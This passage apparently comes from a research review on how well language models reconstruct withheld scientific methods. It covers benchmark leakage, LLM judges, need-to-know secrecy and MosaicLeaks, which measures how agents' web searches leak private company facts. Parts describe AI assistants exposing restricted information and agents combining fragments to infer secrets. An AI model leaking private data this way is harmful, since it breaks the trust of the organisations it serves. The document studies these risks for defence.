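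Modern knowledge can also enter a model through instruction training, because modern models usually write the example answers. For TypewriterLM, every example answer had to come from a pre-1914 passage and use only words from that passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

To check the cutoffs, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how much each event's description surprised each model:

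surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes,

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the text. The historical models' surprise began to rise around their cutoffs and stayed higher for later events, while that of a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed roughly flat. So the historical models mostly lack later knowledge, as a rediscovery test requires. The experiment doesn't test whether they can infer any of that knowledge, and Luo and colleagues leave forecasting from historical models to future work.

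They also asked the models about individual events. Under their strict rule, an answer must give the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question. Under the relaxed rule, the year is not required.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, 13 billion parameters | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
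| TypewriterLM, 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column probably understates how much later knowledge got into the training data, because these models also fail to recall most events from before their cutoffs. If TypewriterLM recalls leaked events as readily as earlier ones, its 0.6% implies that about 0.6 / 20.3 = 3% of the later events were in its training data. The share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in only a few volumes, or lower, if the relaxed rule passed some lucky elaborations.

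The models' weakness limits what we can learn from them. On an easy set of school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43.3% correctly, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Unfamiliar modern English explains some of this gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. If a model this weak fails to propose general relativity, we learn almost nothing about whether the theory could be reconstructed from the physics of 1913. A success would be impressive, provided that no later volume had got into the training data. Stronger historical models are difficult to build because old text is limited, and Luo and colleagues already trained TypewriterLM on its whole collection about 2.6 times over.

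### Removing the answer from the description

A description can leak the answer even to a model that has never seen the paper. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *AAAR-1.0*, an early test of mostly 2024 models. They gave models the part of a paper that comes before its first experiment and asked them to propose the experiments. Authors often announce their experiments in the introduction, so the researchers used GPT-4 to delete any sentence that might reveal them. This removed about 9.8% of the sentences, but any clue that GPT-4 didn't recognise stayed in.

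*INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the text of each of 476 computer-science papers with a short brief, which a language model wrote from the title and abstract. The brief kept the motivation and constraints but left out the paper's identity, mechanism and results. An audit without search tools looked for briefs that still gave away the paper's identity, and a second check measured how many words each brief shared with the original. These checks sorted the briefs into clean and flagged sets. Agents then searched for the earlier work that each paper had built on, using only literature from at least three months before the paper appeared, which excludes papers by other groups working on the same idea at the same time.

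Claude Opus 5 did best, finding at least one of the listed works for 72.3% of the papers. These safeguards control what an agent is given and can look up but not what the models remember from training, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

People can accidentally reveal the answer even when they know to leave it out. Kim and colleagues reworded 130 of the 894 questions that ScholarCatalyst's authors had approved, because a phrase either revealed the eventual solution or treated the work as finished. They also measured how much different kinds of extra information raise a score, by testing an agent built on Gemini 3.7 Flash on 203 questions, 46 of them central and 157 about a particular subfield.

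| What the agent could use besides the question | Central questions | Subfield questions |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the paper collection | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| The same search, plus the web | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| The same search, plus the target paper's title and abstract | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| The same search, plus the target paper's bibliography | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| The target paper's title and abstract, but no search | 0.31 | 0.24 |

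Web access made almost no difference, even though the target paper appeared in the search results for 85 of the 203 questions. Testers therefore can't infer the effect of leakage just by counting how often it occurs. The bibliography helped most because it narrows the collection from 190,896 papers to about 46. That supplies up to log₂(190,896 / 46) ≈ 12 bits for each useful paper. Wen and colleagues also measured hints in bits. The models in *Reconstruction* started from such a list, and Google's co-scientist had the discovering team's own earlier paper.

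BioStudyBench's agents need the literature to learn how earlier studies defined their variables, so Li and colleagues restricted the search tools rather than removing them. The tools return only records dated before the cutoff and block the target paper, and the agents can't search the open web. None of the 8,071 records returned over 17,429 tool calls had a date after the cutoff. This result depends on the recorded dates, which the testers rechecked because some databases enter 1 January when the exact date is missing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an accessible source could still contain an answer.

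### Guessing the finding from the question

A model can also be right because the finding was predictable. In preparing BioStudyBench, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers that appeared after its cutoff. Each question named the population, dataset, exposure and outcome but didn't hint at the result. One paper, for example, examined whether blood magnesium is associated with depressive symptoms in American adults. The model had to predict the direction of the association and whether it would be statistically significant, without data or tools.

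| Papers | Number of papers | Direction and significance both right |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an effect | 1,673 | 83% |
| Reported an effect that the model said it did not know | 1,399 | 81% |
| Reported an effect, using a large US health survey (NHANES) | 418 | 87% |
| Reported an effect, using genetic variants to infer causes | 58 | 62% |
| Reported no effect | 101 | 16% |

Memory probably doesn't explain the model's success. On papers that reported an effect, its success rate was 85% for July, 82% for August and 83% for September, with no clear decline for papers further from its cutoff. Its guesses were best for datasets that researchers have analysed many times, where earlier studies of similar questions suggest what to expect.

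Publication habits also made the guesses look better. About 94% of the papers with a scorable direction reported an effect, so a model that always predicted one would be right about significance 94% of the time. Guessing the direction at random would score only about 50%, so GPT-6 Sol's 83% reflects knowledge of the subject. But it predicted an effect for 61% of the papers that found none. On a test with equal numbers of papers with and without an effect, it would have scored about (83 + 16) / 2 ≈ 50%.

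Expecting an effect would also help a model on FIRE-Bench, whose questions all come from papers with a non-trivial finding. Numerical results can be predictable too. GPT-6 Sol's guess fell within the paper's 95% confidence interval in 52% of the cases where the comparison was possible, although a guess can easily fall within a wide interval.

Li and colleagues used these guesses to choose their tasks. They gave lower scores to findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted, and 25 tasks remained after further checks. They then ran eight models on each task, three times with data and tools and three times with only the question, and averaged the pass rates. The question-only runs are a control like the one in AutoExperiment, where the agent worked without the paper.

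| Model | Pass rate with only the question | Pass rate with data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% |

Even after the screening, GPT-6 Astra passed half the tasks in the control, without looking at any data. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same pass rate with data, but analyzing the data raised Gemini's rate by 55 points and Astra's by 44. Gemini's larger gain doesn't make it the better analyst, because Astra had fewer tasks left to gain on.

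The screening also makes the benchmark less typical of published research, because it favours findings that a strong model guessed wrong. If surprising findings are more likely to be mistaken, some tasks may reward an agent for repeating an error.

### How much detail a match requires

IdeaTaste shows how much a match rate can depend on what the grader compares. A language model summarises each paper and proposal under headings that include the problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then decides for each heading whether a proposal agrees with a human paper. The table gives the share of 2026 papers on machine-learning systems matched by at least one of a model's 300 proposals. The models worked on assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals. The second column shows how often the papers matched one another.

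| Part of the idea | Other human papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Llama 4 Scout's proposals thus match 23.5% of the papers when graded on why the research is worth doing and 1.3% when graded on how to do it. Only the second figure is of much use for judging how well the model reconstructs a withheld method. The low rates for approaches should also be compared with the human column, because published papers seldom share an approach either.

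Zhong and colleagues give an example about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components, called experts, for each word. These models lose time when they have to fetch an expert from slower memory. The human paper trained the router, the part that selects experts, to prefer recently used ones. One proposal also trained the router to reuse experts. Another left the model unchanged and predicted which experts it would need so they could be loaded early. The judge matched both proposals to the paper on problem and motivation, but only the first on approach and plan. A looser rule that required a match only on problem and motivation would count both as rediscoveries.

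### What the judge adds

The choice of judge can also move a score, as it did for AInstein's success rate. A judge's false positives matter most when true matches are rare. If m is the true match rate, s the share of true matches that the judge accepts, and f the share of non-matches that it wrongly accepts, then

reported match rate = m × s + (1 − m) × f.

Suppose 5% of a model's proposals really match the withheld method and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 10% of the others, the reported match rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%, and about two-thirds of the reported matches are false. If a stricter judge still accepts 90% of the true matches but only 3% of the others, the reported rate for the same proposals is 7.4%. Testers can't work out the share of non-matching proposals a judge accepts from an overall agreement figure, such as the F1 of a little over 0.8 that both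 PaperBench and RECLAIM report. They can estimate it by having the judge compare each proposal with a paper it was not written to match.

Automatic measures that count shared words can go wrong in a different way. In another part of AAAR-1.0, Lou and colleagues asked models to explain the reason for each experiment in a paper. They scored the explanations against an expert's by word overlap (ROUGE-L) and by similarity of meaning. People also judged whether the explanations for a sample of 20 papers were acceptable.

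| Source of the explanation | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the experiment's description | 22.1 | 40.3 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.3 | 50.1 | 22.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.8 | 53.0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.5 | 54.8 | 69.7% |
| o1-preview | 29.1 | 58.6 | 76.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B scored highest on word overlap, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than a copy of the input. Human judges, however, ranked Llama last by a wide margin. Scores for similarity of meaning put the models in the same order as the human judges did, but with much smaller gaps between them.

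Grades are also open to doubt when the same model writes and judges the answers. In ScholarCatalyst, GPT-4.1 explained why certain papers would help a project, then judged whether its explanations agreed with the researchers'. It found agreement in 76% of cases, which Kim and colleagues treat as an upper estimate.

### Valid answers that differ from the authors' own

Strict grading has the opposite fault, since it can reject a good answer that differs from what the authors did. In AAAR-1.0, about 28% of the experiments that o1-preview proposed matched one in the paper. Three experts reviewed the unmatched proposals for 15 papers and rated about 36% of o1-preview's as necessary to support the paper's main claim. If that rate held for all the papers, counting the necessary experiments as correct would raise the share from 28% to 28 + 0.36 × 72 ≈ 54%. This estimate is probably too high, because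 nobody ran the experiments and the experts also judged many of the proposals to be unrelated to the paper.

There is less reason to think that strict grading hides good work when models propose research ideas. Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without saying which were which. On a 0 to 100 scale of expected success, proposals that matched a human paper averaged 54, those that matched none averaged 47, and the human papers averaged 71. So the unmatched proposals were, on average, weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked. But reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have lowered their ratings. Some individual proposals did well. One reviewer mistook an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 for a human paper and gave it an overall rating of 75, compared with an average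 of 49 for the real papers.

Even when answers were numerical, some BioStudyBench results depended more on the scoring rule than on the analysis. For the question about magnesium and depression, GLM 5.3 calculated an odds ratio of 0.922, almost exactly the published 0.92, and its report correctly concluded that there was no significant association. But its structured answer gave the direction as "negative" because the estimate was slightly below 1, and this disagreed with the paper's finding of no association.

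In another task, GLM 5.3 had to find the typical share of costs that non-profit hospitals spend on administration. It answered 20.4%, while the paper's figure was 17.9%. The model used a column of the hospitals' cost reports from before certain adjustments. It also tried the adjusted column, which gave 17.4%, but reported that figure only as a secondary check. An expert might defend either column. Li and colleagues accept that a defensible analysis can fall outside their tolerance and that a faulty one can fall within it.

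People who worked on the same project can disagree about which earlier work helped. For one ScholarCatalyst paper, three of its authors marked that work separately. The coauthors' lists contained only 43% to 60% of the papers the first author had marked, partly because the coauthors marked fewer. This is only one paper, but it suggests that even a colleague on the same project can't realistically be expected to score perfectly against one author's list.

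## What the scores say about methods kept secret on purpose

Researchers had published, or meant to publish, nearly all of the methods in these tests. They usually leave out details by accident, because they forget them, run short of space or assume that every reader knows them, and those details often survive in their code or in a paper they cite. A company guarding a training recipe leaves out details on purpose, and it will choose the ones that a rival most needs. It can also check that its talks, job adverts and code releases omit the same details.

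Scores on accidental gaps are therefore a doubtful guide to how well models would fill deliberate ones. Deliberately withheld details are probably idiosyncratic, like most of those in IdeaAMBIG, whereas the details PaperRepro supplied so well were conventional. But some secrets are easy to guess. Most of the early NanoGPT speedrun records applied or adapted existing techniques. If a company had kept one of those secret, a rival could have found which technique worked by trying the known ones.

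### Need-to-know division

A company can't use a secret method without telling some of its employees. Under a need-to-know rule, each employee learns only what their own work requires. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make this rule the central principle for protecting the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They do so because a company can keep a model's weights on a few servers, whereas knowledge of a technique ends up in code, documents, chats and people's memories. Some of the most valuable techniques are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

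Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection and illustrate them with an invented company. One of its teams has a recipe that trains models with much less computing than competitors need. Dr Chen, who works on another team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see |
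| 1 | She reads the whole recipe in the other team's files, which any employee can open |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary |
| 3 | She gets a summary without the recipe's techniques or settings, through a channel that logs the transfer |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique marker |
| 5 | The summary arrives on removable media from people whose names she doesn't know |

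From level 2 upwards, Dr Chen receives only a summary. The higher levels make it harder to steal anything beyond the summary and easier to trace a leak, but she still learns how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. The scenario assumes that nobody could reconstruct the recipe from this. That may well be true of a person reading one summary, but it's less certain for an agent that can also read her team's results and run experiments.

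Some organisations already divide information this way. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model it evaluates an animal codename, and only the researchers working on that evaluation can see what the model writes. For each evaluation, METR also makes a separate copy of its code that only those researchers can open.

AI tools can undermine such divisions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to much of a company's code might show employees information they don't have permission to see. An assistant that serves several teams could also have access to more pieces of a method than any single employee does.

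### The mosaic idea

Intelligence agencies have long worried that harmless pieces of information might add up to a secret. David Pozen examined this "mosaic theory" in a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. According to a summary of his account by Just Security, an online forum on security law, facts that are nearly useless separately can become important when combined. The American government has used the theory mainly to classify documents and to refuse requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and has done so more often since the attacks of September 2001.

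Pozen also thought the mosaic theory especially prone to abuse, according to a radio programme from WNYC Studios. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) points out that the theory is uncontroversial as a claim about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument. The trouble with the argument is that almost any document could be a piece of some mosaic, so an official who never has to show which pieces combine, or into what, can refuse every request. A research manager could refuse colleagues on the same grounds, so it would help to measure how much a given set of fragments reveals.

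### MosaicLeaks

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a language model could infer short facts from a company's private files by reading an agent's web searches. The agents answered 1,001 chains of questions, most of which required both the private files and the web. The model saw only an agent's searches, in order, as a search provider might.

In one example, the agent searches the web twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a grocer called Lee's Market. It then moves on to a different question and searches for something involving 15%. No single search contains the growth rate, but an observer who sees all of them can infer that it was 15%.

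Gurung and colleagues count a run as leaking if the observer gets at least one private fact fully or partly right. Six untrained models leaked in 9.7% to 42.9% of runs. A warning in the instructions cut the rate from 9.7% to 1.9% for Gemma 4 31B but had no effect on StepFun-3.5-Flash. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways, one that rewarded it only for doing the task well and another that also penalised searches that revealed private facts.

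| Version of Qwen3-4B | Chains solved | Web searches per chain | Runs that leaked | Runs that leaked, judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7% | 3.8 | 34.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on the task only | 59.3% | 7.4 | 51.8% | 75.7% |
| Trained on the task and on privacy | 58.1% | 5.1 | 6.5% | 14.3% |

The last column covers 100 of the 344 test chains and uses Opus 4.7 as both observer and judge. The other leakage column uses StepFun-3.5-Flash for both. Opus 4.7 is the more independent check, because StepFun-3.5-Flash also labelled the examples behind the privacy penalty. After privacy training, Opus 4.7 found about twice as many leaks as StepFun-3.5-Flash did, but still far fewer than it had found before training.

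After privacy training, the model searched more often, but only 16.8% of its searches named the company, compared with 42.9% before. An observer who can't tell which company a search is about has little to combine it with.

The clearest evidence that combined searches reveal more than separate ones comes from varying the training penalty. The model still leaked in 15.1% of runs when the penalty covered only what each batch of searches revealed by itself, and in 14.5% when it covered only what a batch added to earlier ones. Penalising both reduced the rate to 6.5%, so some of the leakage seems to have come from combinations that a check on separate batches would miss. However, a batch can contain several searches, so this doesn't show how much an observer learns from one search compared with many.

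*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, by Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), describes tests that are closer to dividing information on a need-to-know basis. They split private facts among several agents so that no agent could reveal the secret alone, and found that someone who questioned them all could still infer it. When each agent tried to work out what the questioner was after, the agents leaked less but also became less useful for ordinary requests. Letting them consult one another before answering gave a better balance between secrecy and usefulness.

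These results show that aggregation is a real risk, but they don't show how easily someone could reconstruct a method. The facts in MosaicLeaks are details such as a percentage or a date, and the searches often contain them. Someone reconstructing a training recipe may need an idea that appears in none of the fragments. Gurung and colleagues also used documents from only three synthetic companies, and their observer saw every search, so they treat the setting as a stress test.

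### Why public scores may be too low

An agent working inside a company may see part of the code, the logs of failed runs and tables of results, which most benchmarks withhold. When Kim and colleagues deleted a single function, the surrounding code helped agents reconstruct it far more than the paper did. According to *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cooperating agents also pass one another plans, search results and stored memories, which reveal a research strategy more directly than the numerical updates institutions exchange when training a model together.

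The agent may also have more time. Claude Fable 5 made about half of its progress on Prime Intellect's version of the speedrun after the first day. Extra time helps only if the agent uses it, and many agents in the replication tests stopped with most of their budget unused. Repeated attempts can also help if someone can recognise the successful one.

Colleagues can guide an agent, as OpenAI's staff did in the February round of First Proof when they suggested which proof strategies to retry. An employee who knows the new recipe changes the data rather than the model's architecture can rule out many wrong ideas in one sentence.

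Published tests also often use weaker models than a company would have. RECLAIM left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and the experiments that varied the hints for a faster training script used models from early 2025.

### Why they may be too high

Most benchmarks give the agent a paper or a summary of one. Authors write papers to be understood, so they define their terms, explain their reasons and put the steps in order. A fragment of a secret method is more likely to be a few lines of a log or a chat message full of codenames. Lin and Sie's models all found the central idea once they had the abstract, but an abstract is meant to state that idea.

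Agents in a benchmark are also told that there is something to find, as when Prime Intellect told its agents that a better method existed. A company that sees a rival train models more cheaply can't be sure that the rival has a new method, because the rival may have negotiated a better price for its processors. Being given the question can also help. In MosaicLeaks, StepFun-3.5-Flash fully recovered a private fact in 18.7% of the untrained model's runs when it was given the questions to answer, and in 11.7% when it had to work out what the searches revealed without them. Opus 4.7 did so in 18.0% of runs with the questions and 23.0% without them, so a stronger observer may not need them.

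Many tests also supply a target score. RECLAIM gave its agents the accuracy they had to reach, and PaperRepro's system could adjust its code until the score matched. Someone trying to rebuild a secret method may not know how well the original performs, and so can't tell a correct version from one that is nearly right.

Testers also choose papers that are easy to rerun and check. FIRE-Bench and RECLAIM both favoured experiments that needed little computing, and the speedrun trains a very small model. Testing a recipe for a frontier model could take far more computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

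How much these biases matter depends on who is trying to recover the method. An outsider with a press release lacks most of what a benchmark supplies, so public scores probably overstate the outsider's chances. An agent inside the company may know that the method exists and have the method's results as a target. Its main remaining obstacles are then the cost of experiments and how obscure the fragments are, so public scores could easily understate its chances.

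### The added chance of recovery

A company deciding whether to share a fragment needs to know how much the fragment would improve someone's chance of recovering the method:

added chance = P(recovery | public knowledge and fragments, cost c) − P(recovery | public knowledge, cost c).

Here c is the most that the person or agent can spend on the attempt in money, time and computing. The company must also decide beforehand what counts as recovery, such as finding the same procedure or matching its results. The second term corresponds to the no-description control, and when it is high, a fragment can add little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask the related question of how long a technique will stay valuable before someone else discovers it independently.

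The company can then weigh the risk of sharing against the benefit. Suppose its secret is worth $20 million and sharing a summary with another team adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a rival recovers it. The expected loss is 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million, so sharing is worthwhile if the team would gain more than that.

### Two fragments that reveal more together

The invented recipe from the start of the report shows why a company can't simply assess each fragment separately. The recipe cuts training time by dropping documents the model no longer learns from, which a small helper model selects. Suppose a rival can think of 20 equally likely explanations for the faster training, including the right one, and can test each with one experiment.

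The rival might obtain either of two fragments. One is a log showing that the company rebuilds its training batches every 500 steps, which fits five of the 20 explanations. The other is a computing schedule showing that a much smaller model trains alongside the main one, which fits four. Only the true explanation fits both. The table shows the rival's chance of finding it.

| Experiments the rival can afford | No fragment | Log only | Schedule only | Both |
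|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With one experiment, the log adds 15 percentage points and the schedule adds 20, so their separate effects sum to 35. Together they add 95. A reviewer who approved any fragment that added less than 25 points would release both, and the rival would have the idea. (The log also gives away the setting, 500.)

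The extra 60 points arise because each bit of information doubles the rival's chance. The log supplies log₂(20/5) = 2 bits and the schedule log₂(20/4) ≈ 2.3 bits, for a total of log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. Together they raise the rival's chance from 5% to 5% × 4 × 5 = 100%. Two fragments can therefore be dangerous together without any special connection between them, as long as each rules out different explanations.

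The result depends on how many experiments the rival can run. With four experiments, the log raises the chance of recovery by 60 percentage points and the schedule raises it by 80. Having both also raises it by 80, because the schedule alone is enough. With 20 experiments, neither raises the chance of recovery, but having both saves the rival up to 19 experiments. An estimate of the added chance therefore means little unless it states how many experiments the rival can run.

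A real rival might never think of the right explanation, and then no fragment would lead them to it by elimination. Some fragments also overlap, so a second log showing the same 500-step pattern, for example, wouldn't rule out any more explanations.

### A study that would measure it

A company could measure the added chance with finished methods it plans to publish, since a leak of one of these would do it less harm. Before any runs, each method's developers would write down its idea, implementation and settings. They would then collect real fragments, such as a summary that one team sent another, a log or an announcement, without rewriting them for clarity.

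The same agent would attempt each task with no fragments, with each fragment alone and with the fragments together, at several budgets, and could always use the public literature. Two fragments give four conditions, but ten give 1,024, so the testers would have to focus on the sets that someone could realistically hold, such as one team's files or everything that a shared coding assistant can open.

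Detecting a rise in the chance of recovery from 10% to 30% takes about 60 runs per condition by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). Four conditions at one budget would need about 240 runs. If each run were allowed $3,000 of model use, the amount Kirgis and colleagues allowed, testing a single method could cost up to $720,000. Measuring how the fragments interact would take more runs, and learning anything general would require testing several methods.

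Some tasks should contain fragments from projects with no new method, so that the agent can't assume there is a secret to find and the company can measure how often it invents a method. People who know the real method but not which fragments the agent saw would score the idea, the implementation and the settings separately. The company would also need to run the model where its provider keeps no data, as the First Proof contributors had to.

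No published study seems to have done this. Kirgis and colleagues come close to the condition without fragments, because their agents received only the question behind an unpublished project and no guidance specific to it. But they graded the quality of the resulting papers, not whether the agents had found the same method. Lin and Sie varied how much of an unpublished manuscript their models saw, but they tested only one method and used text written to explain it. Wen and colleagues measured how much information a model needs, but their guide already had the answer. OpenAI has built a test from bottlenecks in its own past research, but it measures whether models can solve the problems, not how much each fragment helps.

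In September 2026, *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* recommended that institutions measure leakage on scientific tasks, separately for each channel and observer, and set a limit on what an observer can infer about a protected hypothesis. Companies may already have done something similar in private. They would have little reason to publish the results, because doing so would show rivals which fragments are worth looking for.
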